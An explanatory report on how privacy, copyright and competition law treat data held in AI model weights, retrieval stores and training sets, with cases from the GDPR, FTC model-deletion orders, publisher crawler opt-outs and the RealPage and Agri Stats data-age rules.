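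A model shouldn't always follow the document, either. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* cites an experiment in which GPT-5.2 had to answer from its own knowledge while its context contained plausible information that contradicted that knowledge. Its accuracy fell from 89.2% to 33.7%. A company therefore can't just train a model to always trust its document store, because a wrong or malicious document would override correct knowledge.

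The model has no simple switch that makes it ignore what it has learned. Researchers have looked for one among attention heads, small components that control how earlier tokens affect the next one. Some heads seem to favour learned information and others the context. But *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) reports that Li and colleagues (2025) found that heads can change roles when the conflict between the two sources changes slightly.

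These conflicts matter most when an operator corrects or deletes a record. A corrected rent at least gives the model a newer figure to follow. If the property manager deletes the record, nothing in the context contradicts the model's memory, and it may still answer from its weights. The manager can check for this by asking the model about deleted records with the store disconnected. A correct answer suggests that the model learned the information, provided it couldn't have guessed it. A wrong answer is less informative, as in the tests of unlearning.

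## Does privacy law treat a trained model like a database?

European privacy law lets a person ask a company to correct a false record about them or, on certain grounds, to erase it. These rights work well for the documents in a training set or a retrieval store, which a company can find and delete. Regulators disagree about whether a model's weights contain personal data, so it is much less clear what someone can demand once a model has learned the false statement.

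### One false statement in three places

Suppose a website wrongly reports that a German landlord evicted a tenant, Lena Vogt, for not paying her rent. An AI developer trains a language model on the page. A letting agency uses that model in a chatbot and saves the page in the chatbot's retrieval store. Vogt asks both companies to erase the claim.

Her requests fall under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which covers any information relating to an identifiable person, whether true or false. Article 5 requires companies to keep such data accurate. Article 16 gives people the right to have it corrected, and Article 17 gives them the right to have it erased in some cases, such as when a company has processed it unlawfully.

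AI developers often train without consent and rely on "legitimate interest", a legal basis that applies only if the person's interests do not outweigh the company's. Vogt can object under Article 21, and a successful objection is another ground for erasure.

The developer has to treat the training set like any other collection of files and can delete the page from it. The agency can delete the page from its retrieval store, but neither deletion changes the model's weights.

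| Where the claim is | Does the GDPR apply? | What the company can do | What may remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training set | Yes | Delete the page and exclude it from later training | The claim in the existing weights |
| Weights | Disputed | Retrain without the page, or try unlearning | Traces that further training could bring back |
| Retrieval store | Yes | Correct or delete the entry | Copies in caches and logs, and anything in the weights |
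| The chatbot's answers | Yes | Filter or correct them | Whatever produced them |

If the weights contain personal data, Vogt can in principle demand that the developer remove the claim from them, although unlearning methods cannot yet reliably remove a single statement from a large language model. If the weights do not contain personal data, she can only make demands about the files and the chatbot's inputs and outputs.

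### Hamburg's argument that weights contain no personal data

Hamburg's data protection authority (HmbBfDI) took the view most favourable to developers. Its *Discussion Paper* (2024) starts from how a language model splits text into tokens. The name "Mia Müller" becomes "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller", fragments that also occur in many other words. Training makes "ller" more likely to follow "Mü" in some contexts, which the authority regards as a pattern in the language rather than information about Mia Müller.

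The EU's highest court has treated IP addresses, vehicle identification numbers and exam answers as personal data. Hamburg's data protection authority argues that these all point to a particular person or their property, while tokens and the learned relationships between them do not. It concludes that storing a language model does not count as processing personal data, so nobody has a right to access the weights or have them corrected or erased. Denmark's authority had reached a similar conclusion in 2023, comparing a model to a statistical report that contains only aggregate results.

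The argument about fragments would also apply to an ordinary text file, which stores a name as a series of numbers, none of which refers to anyone by itself. The right test is whether the numbers together can produce the statement. For some texts they can. Llama 3.1 70B, for example, can reproduce text from Harry Potter, and general patterns of English don't explain that.

HmbBfDI anticipates this objection and replies that a model may produce a true statement by chance, and that extracting training data usually takes a deliberate attack. Under EU case law, a means of identification does not count if it is illegal or takes disproportionate effort, and HmbBfDI thinks such attacks may be both. One research team put the cost of extracting personal information at $200. HmbBfDI answers that this covered 25 million queries but not the expertise or the work of checking the results against nine terabytes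 of text.

That reply works better for obscure facts than for well-known ones. VISCHER (2024), a law firm, points out that anyone can learn the name of Switzerland's data protection commissioner by asking ChatGPT who holds the post. Vogt would not need the training data to recognise a claim about herself, either. Hamburg also advises companies to protect their models against extraction attacks, which is an odd precaution if there is nothing to extract. (It doubts that whatever came out would legally count as personal data.)

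### The European Board's test

Ireland's privacy regulator asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's national privacy regulators, whether a model trained on personal data is always anonymous. The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) answers that it is not always anonymous, because information about people may remain "absorbed" in the weights and still be recoverable.

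Under the Board's test, a model is anonymous only if two probabilities are "insignificant" for every person in the training data: the probability that someone could extract that person's data directly from the model, and the probability that someone could obtain it by querying the model, intentionally or by accident. Regulators have to consider all the means that anyone is reasonably likely to use, taking into account their cost, the time they take and the available technology. A model that only a company's employees can use might therefore pass, but would fail if the company published its weights.

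A developer that claims its model is anonymous has to supply the evidence. Regulators can ask how it chose its sources, what personal data it removed before training, whether it used methods such as differential privacy, and how the model performed against known attacks. Passing a test shows resistance only to the attacks that the test included. If the documents don't support the claim, a regulator can find that the developer breached its duty to demonstrate compliance, even if nobody has extracted any data from the model.

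The Board's test fits the evidence on memorisation better than Hamburg's rule does, because the model's ability to reproduce Vogt's story depends largely on how many sites copied it. Baden-Württemberg's authority had already moved towards the Board's approach. According to A&O Shearman's *Baden-Wuerttemberg DPA updates guidance on processing personal data in relation to AI*, it expects providers to assess whether outsiders could obtain personal data from a system's output.

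However, the test has two practical problems. It classifies a whole model, while an erasure request concerns one person. A chatbot that can recite the biographies of famous people from its weights would probably fail, but this would not show that the weights contain anything about Vogt. The result can also change, because a model that is anonymous when published might stop being so when someone invents a better attack, and by then the developer can no longer recall the copies.

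### California's answer

California's Assembly Bill 1008, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on September 28, 2024, addresses the question through the definition of personal information. According to *Do LLMs Contain Personal Information?* by Francis, Do and Gray, the law recognises that personal information can exist in "abstract digital formats", including compressed files, encrypted files and "artificial intelligence systems that are capable of outputting personal information".

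An earlier draft, summarised by the California Senate Judiciary Committee, referred to "the model weights of artificial neural networks". The final wording is broader and vaguer. An AI system usually includes search tools and a retrieval store, so a chatbot can be "capable of outputting" Vogt's record by looking it up, even if the weights contain nothing about her. The law avoids the argument over weights but does not specify which part of the system a company must change when someone asks for erasure.

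In a joint letter published by the trade association CCIA (2024), technology companies had asked the governor to veto the bill, calling the description of an AI system as a format "inaccurate and misleading". They had a point, since a system is more than a way of storing something. The comparison with a compressed file makes sense for text that a model has memorised and can reproduce, but not for a false statement that the model has made up, because there was no original to compress.

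The law may also have less effect than its wording suggests. According to a memo from California's privacy agency (CPPA, 2024), "publicly available information", as the state defines it, is not personal information. Much of what developers collect from the web could meet that definition.

### When the training was unlawful

Suppose a regulator finds that the developer had no legal basis for training on the page about Vogt. The EDPB considers three situations:

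- **The developer runs the model itself, and the model still contains personal data.** Regulators decide case by case whether this use is lawful too. If the developer relies on legitimate interest, the earlier breach counts against it.
- **Another company, such as the letting agency, runs the model.** The agency must make its own appropriate check of how the developer built it. It should ask where the data came from and whether a regulator or court has already found a breach. Greater risks call for a more thorough check.
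- **The developer made the model anonymous first.** If running the model involves no personal data, the GDPR does not apply to running it, and the earlier breach does not make its use unlawful. Regulators can still act against the training itself.

In the second situation, Hamburg's data protection authority (HmbBfDI) holds that unlawful training does not affect the lawfulness of another company's use, because it thinks weights never contain personal data. On that view the letting agency could ignore the model's history, which the Board would require it to ask about.

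The third situation leaves a gap in deterrence, because a developer could break the law to build a better model and keep the benefit, provided nobody could extract anyone's data from it. The Board's reasoning is still a fair reading of the GDPR, which is mainly meant to protect people's data, not to prevent unfair commercial advantage. National law can be stricter. The Board notes that Italy's privacy code prohibits using data processed in breach of the rules.

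### Complaints about false answers

Regulators have had few chances to apply these ideas to one person's request. In April 2024 the Austrian campaign group noyb complained about ChatGPT on behalf of a public figure whose date of birth the chatbot repeatedly got wrong. The Star's *OpenAI's ChatGPT targeted in Austrian privacy complaint* (2024) reports that noyb said OpenAI had refused to correct or erase the date because correction was impossible. The group also said OpenAI had not disclosed what data it held about the man or where it came from.

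The second complaint concerned Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian who asked ChatGPT who he was. According to Fortune (2025), it falsely answered that he had murdered two of his sons and been sentenced to 21 years in prison.

Holmen's case is harder than Vogt's. Vogt can point to a web page that a company could delete, but the model seems to have invented the story about Holmen, so the training set may contain no false document. According to noyb's case file, Holmen complained to Norway's regulator, asking it to make OpenAI delete the defamatory output and fine-tune the model to stop such errors. Ireland's regulator had taken over as lead authority by June 2025, and the file still listed the case as pending in early 2026.

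By then, OpenAI had added web search to ChatGPT for questions about people, and the murder story no longer appeared. This runtime fix gave the model better information to rely on, but the story could return if someone used the same weights without the search.

Italy's regulator went furthest, fining OpenAI €15 million in November 2024 for several breaches of the GDPR. The Court of Rome annulled the decision on March 18, 2026. *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe*, an article from the Cross-Border Data Forum, describes the record in its subtitle as "One Fine, Zero Survivors".

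### German guidance on retrieval systems

Germany's federal and state authorities have issued more specific joint guidance on systems like the letting agency's. Datenschutzkonferenz's *Orientierungshilfe zu datenschutzrechtlichen Besonderheiten generativer KI-Systeme mit RAG-Methode* (2025) treats the retrieval store much like a conventional database. The operator can therefore usually meet requests to access, correct or erase data in the store, and can apply ordinary retention periods.

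The authorities describe the problem of applying the same rights to the language model itself as "largely unsolved". Adding a store does not make an unlawfully trained model lawful, though it can reduce some of the risks. A company that needs the model only for its language ability can choose a smaller one, which may have memorised less personal data. In some circumstances, the store can therefore help a company show that its interests outweigh those of the people concerned.

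A store also creates a privacy risk. The operator usually does not know what personal data the model has learned. If the agency's chatbot retrieves Vogt's rental application, the model might combine it with the eviction story from its weights. This could breach the GDPR's rule that a company may use data only for the purpose it was collected for. The authorities warn that the answer may not show that the model combined the two.

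The authorities are also sceptical of web search. An operator has to check that an outside source is lawful to use, suitable and accurate, and they say systems with web search regularly fail to meet these requirements. The fix that stopped ChatGPT from repeating the story about Holmen could therefore create a compliance problem for a company that copied it.

### What the Digital Omnibus would change

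The EU is negotiating amendments to the GDPR as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. The European Commission's original proposal, from November 2025, included a new Article 88c to confirm that companies can rely on legitimate interest when they develop or operate AI.

Member states opposed the article in April 2026, as Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI* reported. By September, the draft mentioned the idea only in a recital, an explanatory passage that creates no rule of its own. The *Joint Industry Letter Digital Omnibus* (2026) objected that this did not give businesses enough certainty. The Council, which represents the member states, then restored the provision as Article 88bis in the position it agreed on October 21.

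According to KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), the new article would cover both developing and operating a model, without requiring consent for either. Training and runtime use would therefore have the same legal basis.

Critics disagree with the Council about how much protection would remain. noyb's *AI* (2026) argues that the text would make almost any use of personal data "in the context of AI" automatically lawful. By contrast, Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, reports that the legal basis would still be Article 6 of the GDPR, with its right to object. ztfr.eu's *The Digital Omnibus and AI* calls that right "largely theoretical" after training, because there is no obvious way to remove one person's contribution from a model.

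White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that the Council also rejected the Commission's plan to narrow the definition of personal data. If that decision holds, the Board's test for weights will still apply. None of this is law yet. The European Parliament expects to adopt its position in February 2027 and will then negotiate with the Council and the Commission.

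### US orders to delete models

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal law against unfair and deceptive business practices, has been readier to make companies destroy models. In 2019 it ordered Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had obtained Facebook users' data by deception, to delete both the data and any algorithms derived from it. Several settlements since then have included similar terms:

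- **Everalbum (2021)** ran a photo storage app and misled users about its use of face recognition. It had used their photos to develop face recognition technology. It agreed to delete the models and algorithms it had developed with users' photos and videos.
- **WW International and its subsidiary Kurbo (2022)** offered a weight-loss app to children as young as eight and collected their data without proper parental consent. They agreed to pay $1.5 million, delete the data and destroy any algorithms derived from it.
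- **Rite Aid (2023)**, a pharmacy chain, used face recognition to look for suspected shoplifters and wrongly flagged many customers. It accepted a five-year ban on using the technology for surveillance and agreed to delete the images and any models or algorithms built from them.
- **Avast (2024)**, a security software company, sold its users' browsing data through a subsidiary. It agreed to delete that data and the products and algorithms the subsidiary had derived from it.

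Rite Aid's settlement required the company to delete both its stored gallery of suspects' faces and any models trained on those images. The company's system compared shoppers' faces with the gallery, so the deletions removed what the system consulted at runtime as well as anything learned from the images.

The FTC's approach depends on how a company obtained its data, not on whether the model contains personal data. Commissioner Rohit Chopra wrote that Everalbum had to "forfeit the fruits of its deception". On this reasoning, a company loses the model even if nobody could recover a face from the weights. European regulators could still punish the unlawful training of such a model, but the Board would not treat its later use as unlawful for that reason. The FTC's remedy adds a deterrent that the Board's approach lacks, but it does little for someone like Vogt, who wants one false statement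 removed rather than the whole model destroyed.

### Is deleting a whole model proportionate?

European regulators can also order a company to delete a model, but the EDPB reserves this for cases where a narrower remedy is not possible. A regulator can impose a fine, suspend the processing or order the company to erase the unlawful part of a dataset. Before going further, it should consider the risk to the people concerned, the seriousness of the breach, how much personal data was involved and what is technically and financially feasible. It can also consider whether the company could fix the problem by retraining the model.

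These factors support deletion in a case like Everalbum's, where the models did one job, the company had developed them with photos from users it had misled, and it could build replacements from lawful data. The same factors weigh against deletion in Vogt's case. Her page is one of billions in the training set, and deleting a general-purpose model would take a service away from millions of people over a statement the model might never repeat.

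Large models should not always be exempt from deletion. If cost alone decided which models were deleted, the developers that had collected the most data and spent the most on training would face the least risk of it. A model trained largely on stolen medical records should be a candidate for deletion however much it cost.

For individual requests, a deadline tied to the developer's next model seems more workable. The developer would immediately remove the page from its training set and block the claim in the current model's outputs until it next trains a model from scratch. The order would have to cover fine-tuned versions of the old model and models trained on its outputs, since either could retain the claim. It could not reach copies of the weights that others had already downloaded.

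### What a runtime block leaves undone

Until the developer retrains, Vogt would have to rely on a block. According to CPO Magazine's *Austrian GDPR Complaint Claims OpenAI Refuses to Correct Potentially Libelous ChatGPT Hallucinations*, the Austrian complaint alleged that OpenAI would not correct false statements about people and would only try to filter or block requests tied to their names.

A block on Lena Vogt's name can suppress true information about her and about anyone else with that name, but it may miss a question about "the tenant evicted from 14 Lindenstrasse". It also requires the developer to keep her name.

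The block is least useful when the claim never appears in the model's output. Suppose the letting agency uses the chatbot to rank rental applicants. If the model associates Vogt's name with an eviction, it might rank her lower without giving a reason, and an output filter would have nothing to catch. The agency could reduce this risk by removing applicants' names before giving the applications to the model.

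The EDPB accepts output filters as one way to reduce the risks of a deployed model, and EU lawmakers have considered giving such measures a larger role. A 2026 draft from the Council's Cypriot presidency covered sensitive data, such as health records, that ends up in an AI model. Agence Europe reported that if erasing it would take disproportionate effort, such as re-engineering the model, the company would instead have to protect the data "against any further processing". A company could at least attempt this if it runs the model on its own servers, but not if it has published the weights.

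## How do publishers and copyright law separate training from retrieval?

News publishers are often more selective than Lena Vogt, who wanted a false claim removed from every part of a system. A publisher may let an AI company use its articles for retrieval but not training, or the reverse. Some companies' technical controls allow that choice, while others allow only part of it. Courts and officials have so far been more lenient about training than about retrieval.

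### Why a publisher might allow only one use

Suppose a Nashville newspaper spends a month investigating evictions and publishes an article with advertisements around it. An AI company that trains on the article copies it once, and the model probably retains little of it. A chatbot with web search can fetch and summarize the article whenever someone asks about evictions in Nashville. Each summary may replace a visit to the newspaper's site that would have earned advertising income. The newspaper might therefore tolerate training but refuse retrieval, or charge for each retrieval.

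Other publishers prefer to allow retrieval rather than training, because a retrieved article usually comes with a link that some readers follow, while training sends them no readers. A dictionary publisher may also worry that a model trained on its definitions will supply them without looking them up.

### Separate crawlers

Companies collect web pages with programs called crawlers. A site's owner can post a file, robots.txt, that names particular crawlers and lists the pages they should avoid. The file is a request that crawlers can ignore.

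Some AI companies use a different crawler for each purpose:

| Company | Training | Search index | Pages a user asks about |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPTBot | OAI-SearchBot | ChatGPT-User |
| Anthropic | ClaudeBot | Claude-SearchBot | Claude-User |
| Perplexity | None | PerplexityBot | Perplexity-User |

The newspaper can block GPTBot and allow OAI-SearchBot, so that ChatGPT can find the investigation but OpenAI should not train on it. The newspaper has less control over visits triggered by a user. OpenAI and Perplexity both say robots.txt need not apply to these visits, while Anthropic promises to follow the file for training, search and user-triggered visits.

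It is harder for publishers to keep their pages out of Google's AI answers while staying in its search results. Google tells website owners that its AI answers retrieve pages from the ordinary search index. These answers include AI Overviews, which appear with the search results, and AI Mode, a more conversational kind of search. A newspaper that blocked Google's main crawler to avoid appearing in AI answers would eventually disappear from ordinary results too.

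Google instead offers settings that control how it uses a page after collecting it. One is Google-Extended, a name that site owners can list in robots.txt. According to Search Engine Journal, it covers training future Gemini models and retrieval, which Google calls "grounding", in the Gemini app and a service for developers. It does not keep a site out of AI Overviews or AI Mode. An older tag, nosnippet, keeps a page's content out of AI Overviews but also removes the excerpt under its ordinary search result.

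In June 2026 Google began testing a switch that lets sites opt out of AI answers in search, and by the end of August it was rolling the switch out worldwide (Schwartz, 2026, *Google Search Console AI performance reports and Search generative AI control*). According to Google's help page, *Search generative AI control*, a site that opts out no longer supplies content for these answers or gets visits from them. Its ordinary ranking does not suffer. The switch does not affect training, and the page refers site owners to Google-Extended for that.

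Within search, the newspaper can now refuse either use and allow the other. In the Gemini app it cannot, because Google-Extended refuses both together.

### Signals that describe a use

Blocking crawlers by name requires a publisher to keep up with every new crawler. An alternative is to state which uses are acceptable, whoever the visitor is. Cloudflare, a company that handles traffic for millions of websites, introduced such a system in September 2025. A site owner adds a line like this to robots.txt:

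```
Content-Signal: search=yes, ai-input=no, ai-train=no
```

Cloudflare manages the robots.txt files of 3.8 million domains. In those files it chose to allow "search" (links and short excerpts), refuse "ai-train" (training and fine-tuning) and leave "ai-input" (giving the page to a model at runtime) blank. The default therefore includes no preference about runtime use, which is likely to reduce a news site's visits the most.

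The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, is working on a common vocabulary. Its working group began with categories based on what a company does with the material, such as training. At a meeting in Zürich, it moved towards categories based on the output, according to Open Future's *Evolution of the AI preference vocabulary during the Zürich interim meeting* (2026).

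Under the proposal that followed, a publisher could refuse to let its work be used to train foundation models (large general-purpose models) and still appear in search. The IETF described "search" as output that links to its source and represents it only with verbatim excerpts, not summaries. This is a sensible place to draw the line, because a search engine can use AI to rank pages without replacing anyone's article. The IETF's *AI Preferences (aipref)* page gave August 2026 as the target for a proposed standard, but *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences* (Keller and Thomson, 2026) was still a draft in September.

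### Do crawlers obey?

Many AI bots ignore robots.txt. TollBit, a company that helps websites charge AI bots, reported that the share of AI bot visits that ignored the file rose from 3.3% at the end of 2024 to about 13% in the second quarter of 2025. TollBit has a commercial interest in the problem, but academic work has also found noncompliance. *Scrapers Selectively Respect robots.txt Directives* (Kim, Bock and colleagues, 2025) monitored 130 self-identified bots for 40 days while varying the instructions in robots.txt. Bots were less likely to obey stricter instructions, and AI search crawlers rarely checked the file.

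In August 2025, Cloudflare tested whether chatbots respect websites' limits on retrieval. It set up new websites that no search engine had indexed, used robots.txt to disallow all bots, and asked chatbots about the contents. Perplexity gave detailed answers, and Cloudflare concluded that it had used a crawler disguised as an ordinary browser. Perplexity disputed this analysis. ChatGPT read robots.txt and stopped crawling.

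This kind of test works because the chatbot's answer shows that it has read the page. A site's visitor records cannot show whether a company trained on a copy of the page that it got elsewhere.

### Training in court

In the United States, AI companies defend training as fair use, a doctrine that allows some copying without permission. Judges consider, among other things, whether the copy serves a new purpose and whether it harms the market for the original.

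Two federal judges in California ruled in the same week of June 2025 on whether training AI models on copyrighted books is fair use. In Bartz v. Anthropic, Judge William Alsup found that the training was highly transformative and therefore fair use, but that building a permanent library of pirated books was not. Anthropic later agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books, to settle the claims over the pirated copies.

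In Kadrey v. Meta, Judge Vince Chhabria also ruled for the developer, but mainly because the authors had presented too little evidence of harm. He thought training without permission would be unlawful in many cases, because a model could flood the market with competing books.

Neither case depended on copies reaching users. The authors suing Anthropic did not allege that Claude had given anyone their text, and tests in the Meta case extracted no more than 50 words from any plaintiff's book. The evidence could be different for other books, since researchers later extracted nearly all of one Harry Potter novel from a Meta model.

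In November 2025, the Munich Regional Court held that ChatGPT's weights contained copies of the lyrics of nine well-known songs, and that both these copies and ChatGPT's answers infringed copyright. GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters, had shown that ChatGPT could reproduce the lyrics. The judgment was open to appeal. A week earlier, the High Court in London had decided in Getty Images v. Stability AI that an image model was not an "infringing copy", because it did not store the pictures it had trained on. Copyright judges thus disagree about weights much as privacy regulators do, though the two courts applied different laws to different models.

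### Retrieval in court

Retrieval is harder than training to defend as a new purpose. The system copies an article into an index or a context and gives the reader output that may replace the article. In its 2025 report on generative AI training, the US Copyright Office concluded that retrieval was "less likely to be transformative" when it produced summaries or shortened versions of news articles instead of links.

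A group of publishers made a similar argument against Cohere, a Canadian AI company. Cohere asked the court to dismiss the claim about summaries, arguing that the summaries conveyed only facts, which copyright does not protect. Judge Colleen McMahon refused in November 2025 because some of the summaries plausibly also copied the articles' expression and structure. Her decision let the claim proceed but did not settle whether Cohere had infringed.

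Dow Jones and the *New York Post* sued Perplexity in October 2024 over both stages of retrieval: copying articles into its index and reproducing them in answers. In August 2025 a New York judge denied Perplexity's request to dismiss the case or move it to California. The *New York Times* also sued Perplexity that December.

### A singer, some dolphins and the EU's highest court

The EU's Court of Justice is considering its first case on generative AI, Like Company v. Google. Like Company runs free, ad-funded Hungarian news sites. It is relying on the right EU law gives press publishers over online use of their publications, rather than on copyright in the articles.

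*Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* (Rijo, 2026) recounts an example in which a user asked Gemini to summarise an article about a singer who wanted to bring dolphins to Lake Balaton. Gemini described a pool 25 metres long, 15 metres wide and 5 metres deep that did not appear in the article.

Maciej Szpunar, an Advocate General who advises the CJEU, gave his opinion on November 3, 2026 (*Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia*). He thinks the Court should not answer the questions about training. Nothing shows that Google trained on these articles, and he does not regard training as an "online use" of a press publication. He adds that EU law generally permits training under its exception for text and data mining, which covers automated analysis of material the developer can lawfully access. Publishers can opt out of that exception, so their refusal to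 allow training can have legal force in the EU.

Szpunar treats retrieval differently. In his view it can infringe the publisher's right in either of two situations:

- **The chatbot got the article unlawfully**, for example by bypassing a paywall.
- **The answer recognisably reuses the article's form of expression**, to the point that the reader no longer needs the original.

A chatbot may repeat the facts, but paraphrasing does not automatically make an answer lawful. Szpunar also rejects Google's argument that publishers who leave articles free to read implicitly license chatbots to use them. The provider is responsible if such use is inherent in its business model or if it has not taken credible, effective measures against it.

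According to Rijo, Like Company's example would probably fail the test, because anyone who read about the imaginary pool would still need the article to find out what the singer had planned. Courthouse News reported that the company's lawyer called the example only one illustration of a wider problem at the hearing. The opinion does not bind the judges, who have yet to rule.

Szpunar's test protects the Nashville newspaper's wording but not the facts it uncovered. If the investigation found that one landlord had filed 400 evictions, a chatbot could report that number in its own words, and many readers would want nothing else from the article.

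### What the UK requires of Google

Competition regulators have addressed the same problem through Google's market power. On June 3, 2026, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) imposed rules that require Google to let publishers keep pages it collected for search out of its generative AI. Publishers must be able to refuse retrieval in search for a single page or a section of a site, and Google may not demote them in ordinary results for using the controls. The rules apply to answers shown to users in the UK. The CMA says Google has nine months to comply fully and must report on compliance every six months in the first year.

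The CMA's *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026) describes a dispute over whether publishers should have separate controls for training and retrieval outside search, where Google-Extended covers both. Google called this "free-riding" because publishers could keep the traffic from appearing in answers while refusing the training that makes those answers possible. Publishers replied that the two uses serve different purposes and that separate controls would help them bargain. The CMA saw no evidence that its aims required separate controls. That seems too cautious, since a publisher that must allow or refuse both uses together cannot sell one without giving up control of the other.

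The regulator's first proposal did not cover the fine-tuning of models for AI answers in search, and publishers warned that Google could fine-tune on articles it was no longer allowed to retrieve. The final rules cover fine-tuning, but they do not require Google to remove articles already in a model. Google told the regulator that this was not feasible.

Google may not get around a publisher's refusal by, for instance, paying someone else to crawl the site, but it may still use open datasets that contain the same articles. The CMA reasoned that anyone can use those datasets, though for the publisher the result is the same as if Google had got around the refusal.

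Some publishers wanted Google to run separate crawlers for search and AI, which would make compliance easier to monitor. The CMA judged this too costly because Google's main crawler accounts for about half of all web crawling, and a second one would duplicate much of its work.

The European Commission is investigating Google's use of publishers' content under EU competition law. It has asked publishers about Google's new AI opt-out switch, with answers due by August 28 (Stanciuc, 2026, *Brussels is asking publishers whether Google's AI opt-out is any use*). Five French publishers' groups have since complained about AI Overviews, which launched in France in July. Fines can reach 10% of Google's global annual revenue (Rijo, 2026, *Google faces EU complaint from five French publisher groups over AI Overviews*).

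A right to opt out is of little use to publishers that can't risk using it, and publishers told the CMA that some feel unable to leave AI Overviews because the feature is so prominent. Schrepel (2026), in *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes*, criticises Szpunar's opinion for assuming that publishers can bargain, when no competition authority has found that they can. Abu-Fadel (2026), in *Publishers wait for click data before testing Google's AI opt-out*, reports that Google had until December 3 to give UK publishers figures on clicks from its AI answers, and that some were waiting for the figures before trying the opt-out.

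### Does refusing one use matter if the other stays open?

For a news publisher, refusing only training has little immediate effect. The chatbot can fetch the eviction investigation on the day it appears and summarise it, even if no model ever trains on it. The refusal makes future models less likely to memorise the article and gives the newspaper something to license, but it doesn't affect models that have already trained on the newspaper's older work.

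Refusing only retrieval does more for new articles than for old ones. Google's switch generally takes effect within a few days, and the weights of existing models cannot contain an investigation published after they were trained. But the newspaper loses any visits from links in the answers, and Google warns that similar content from other sites may still appear. If a television station repeats the findings, the chatbot can use that report instead, so the refusal works best while the story is exclusive.

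Refusing training matters more for song lyrics, dictionaries and popular novels, which stay useful for years and appear in many copies online. Once a model has memorised them, refusing retrieval achieves little. A training refusal only works if the publisher makes it before the model trains and the developer also excludes the other copies.

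## How old must data be before it stops helping a pricing system?

Competitors' prices stay useful for longer than most news, which goes stale within days, but not for decades like song lyrics. Antitrust authorities have therefore often relied on rules based on the data's age. The waiting period is hard to choose because a rival's rent may be out of date within months, while what a model learned from it about tenants may hold for years.

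### Why RealPage has to wait a year

RealPage may train its models on other owners' records only if the records are at least 12 months old and do not come from active leases. The Justice Department bases both conditions on how long leases last, citing federal statistics showing that 12 months is the most common length and that only about 7% of leases run longer, so most of the rents in the records have come up for renegotiation after a year.

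The two conditions catch different records. Suppose a rival signs three leases on June 1, 2025, and the clock starts that day:

- A six-month lease ends in November 2025, but RealPage cannot train on it until June 2026.
- A 12-month lease expires just as it becomes old enough to use.
- An 18-month lease is old enough in June 2026 but stays active until the end of November. Until then, its record would show what the tenant is paying now and when the apartment might become vacant.

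Whether a lease is active normally depends on the end date the landlord entered. But under the Justice Department's proposed judgment, no lease in a database snapshot or backup counts as active if the copy is at least 16 months old when RealPage puts a model into use. A lease in such a copy could still be running only if it had more than 16 months left when the copy was made. No ordinary one-year lease has that long left, and many longer leases don't either.

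All this reasoning concerns when landlords renegotiate a rent, but the old rent can still predict the new one after that. A tenant who paid $2,000 under last year's lease and has just renewed is probably paying close to $2,000 now. The Department's explanation of the settlement includes no estimate of how well year-old rents predict current ones.

The judgment sets a fixed cutoff date for market surveys instead of a waiting period. Under the 12-month rule, new records become usable every day, so the newest usable one is always about a year old. The survey results that RealPage may still use are from before September 30, 2024, so they only get older. They are already more than two years old and will be about nine if the judgment runs its full seven-year term. But RealPage's software used them to work out a floor plan's position in its market, and that position may still be accurate after the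 rents are out of date, because a building that was among the most expensive in its area in 2024 probably still is.

### Forty-five days for the meat industry

The government chose a much shorter period in its case against Agri Stats, an Indiana company that collected data on prices, costs and output directly from the accounting systems of competing chicken, pork and turkey processors. Agri Stats audited the data and sold detailed comparisons back to the processors, but refused to sell them to grocers and restaurants. The government sued in 2023 and, with six states, filed a proposed settlement in May 2026, shortly before the trial was due to start.

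The case is about reports that people read, not a trained model, but the age rule works like a runtime restriction because it limits what a processor can look up when deciding what to charge or how much to produce.

According to the Justice Department, recent information is riskier because it is more likely to reflect the current market and it lets firms respond to each other's moves. The Department says the degree of risk depends on the industry, and data several months old may still be current where firms renew contracts only every six or twelve months. This helps explain why rent data must age longer than data on chicken breast prices.

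Paragraph VI.E of the proposed judgment, which the government published in the Federal Register (2026), sets three requirements for data about other companies:

- Every figure in a report must rest on data that is at least 45 days old on average.
- If the data reflects a production decision, the company must have made that decision at least 90 days earlier.
- A month's data cannot appear until the first day of the second month after it.

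In the government's example, a report issued on April 1 uses data from February. The figures for February 1 are 59 days old and those for February 28 are 32 days old, so the average is 45.5 days. The same schedule works for every month except January. In a non-leap year, January's data would be 29 to 59 days old on March 1, an average of 44, so Agri Stats would have to wait one more day to average 45.

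This rule changes less than it seems to, because it mainly bars reports like Agri Stats' weekly ones, whose data was only 6 to 13 days old. For chicken, Agri Stats typically published weekly sales reports on Thursdays with the previous week's prices. Its monthly reports already contained data that was between 30 and 60 days old, so they roughly complied before the government sued.

The Agri Stats settlement bans the sales reports whatever the age of the prices in them, so its age rule matters mostly for the remaining data, such as costs, wages and production. Agri Stats must report these as industry averages or averages by quartile, without naming companies or plants, and must offer most of its reports to any interested buyer in the United States.

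The American Economic Liberties Project, which campaigns against monopolies, called the settlement "a slap on the wrist" in *Economic Liberties Condemns DOJ for Dropping Agri Stats Meatpacking Cartel Case* (2026). That is a fair description of the age rule. But the group also wrote that Agri Stats could continue to issue sales reports, which is hard to reconcile with the ban. An Agri Stats subsidiary, Express Markets, will continue to issue a separate set of price reports. These are less detailed, and grocers and restaurants can buy them too.

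### When old data describes the future

The 90-day rule exists because some old facts can still be used to predict what will happen next. The judgment's example is the placement of breeder chicks, the birds that will lay the eggs from which meat chickens hatch. A breeder hen starts laying at about 24 weeks. Her eggs take three weeks to hatch, and the chicks reach slaughter weight six or seven weeks later. So a decision to place more breeder chicks begins to affect the meat supply about 33 weeks (230 days) later. A processor that learns of the decision after 90 days still has more than four months' warning.

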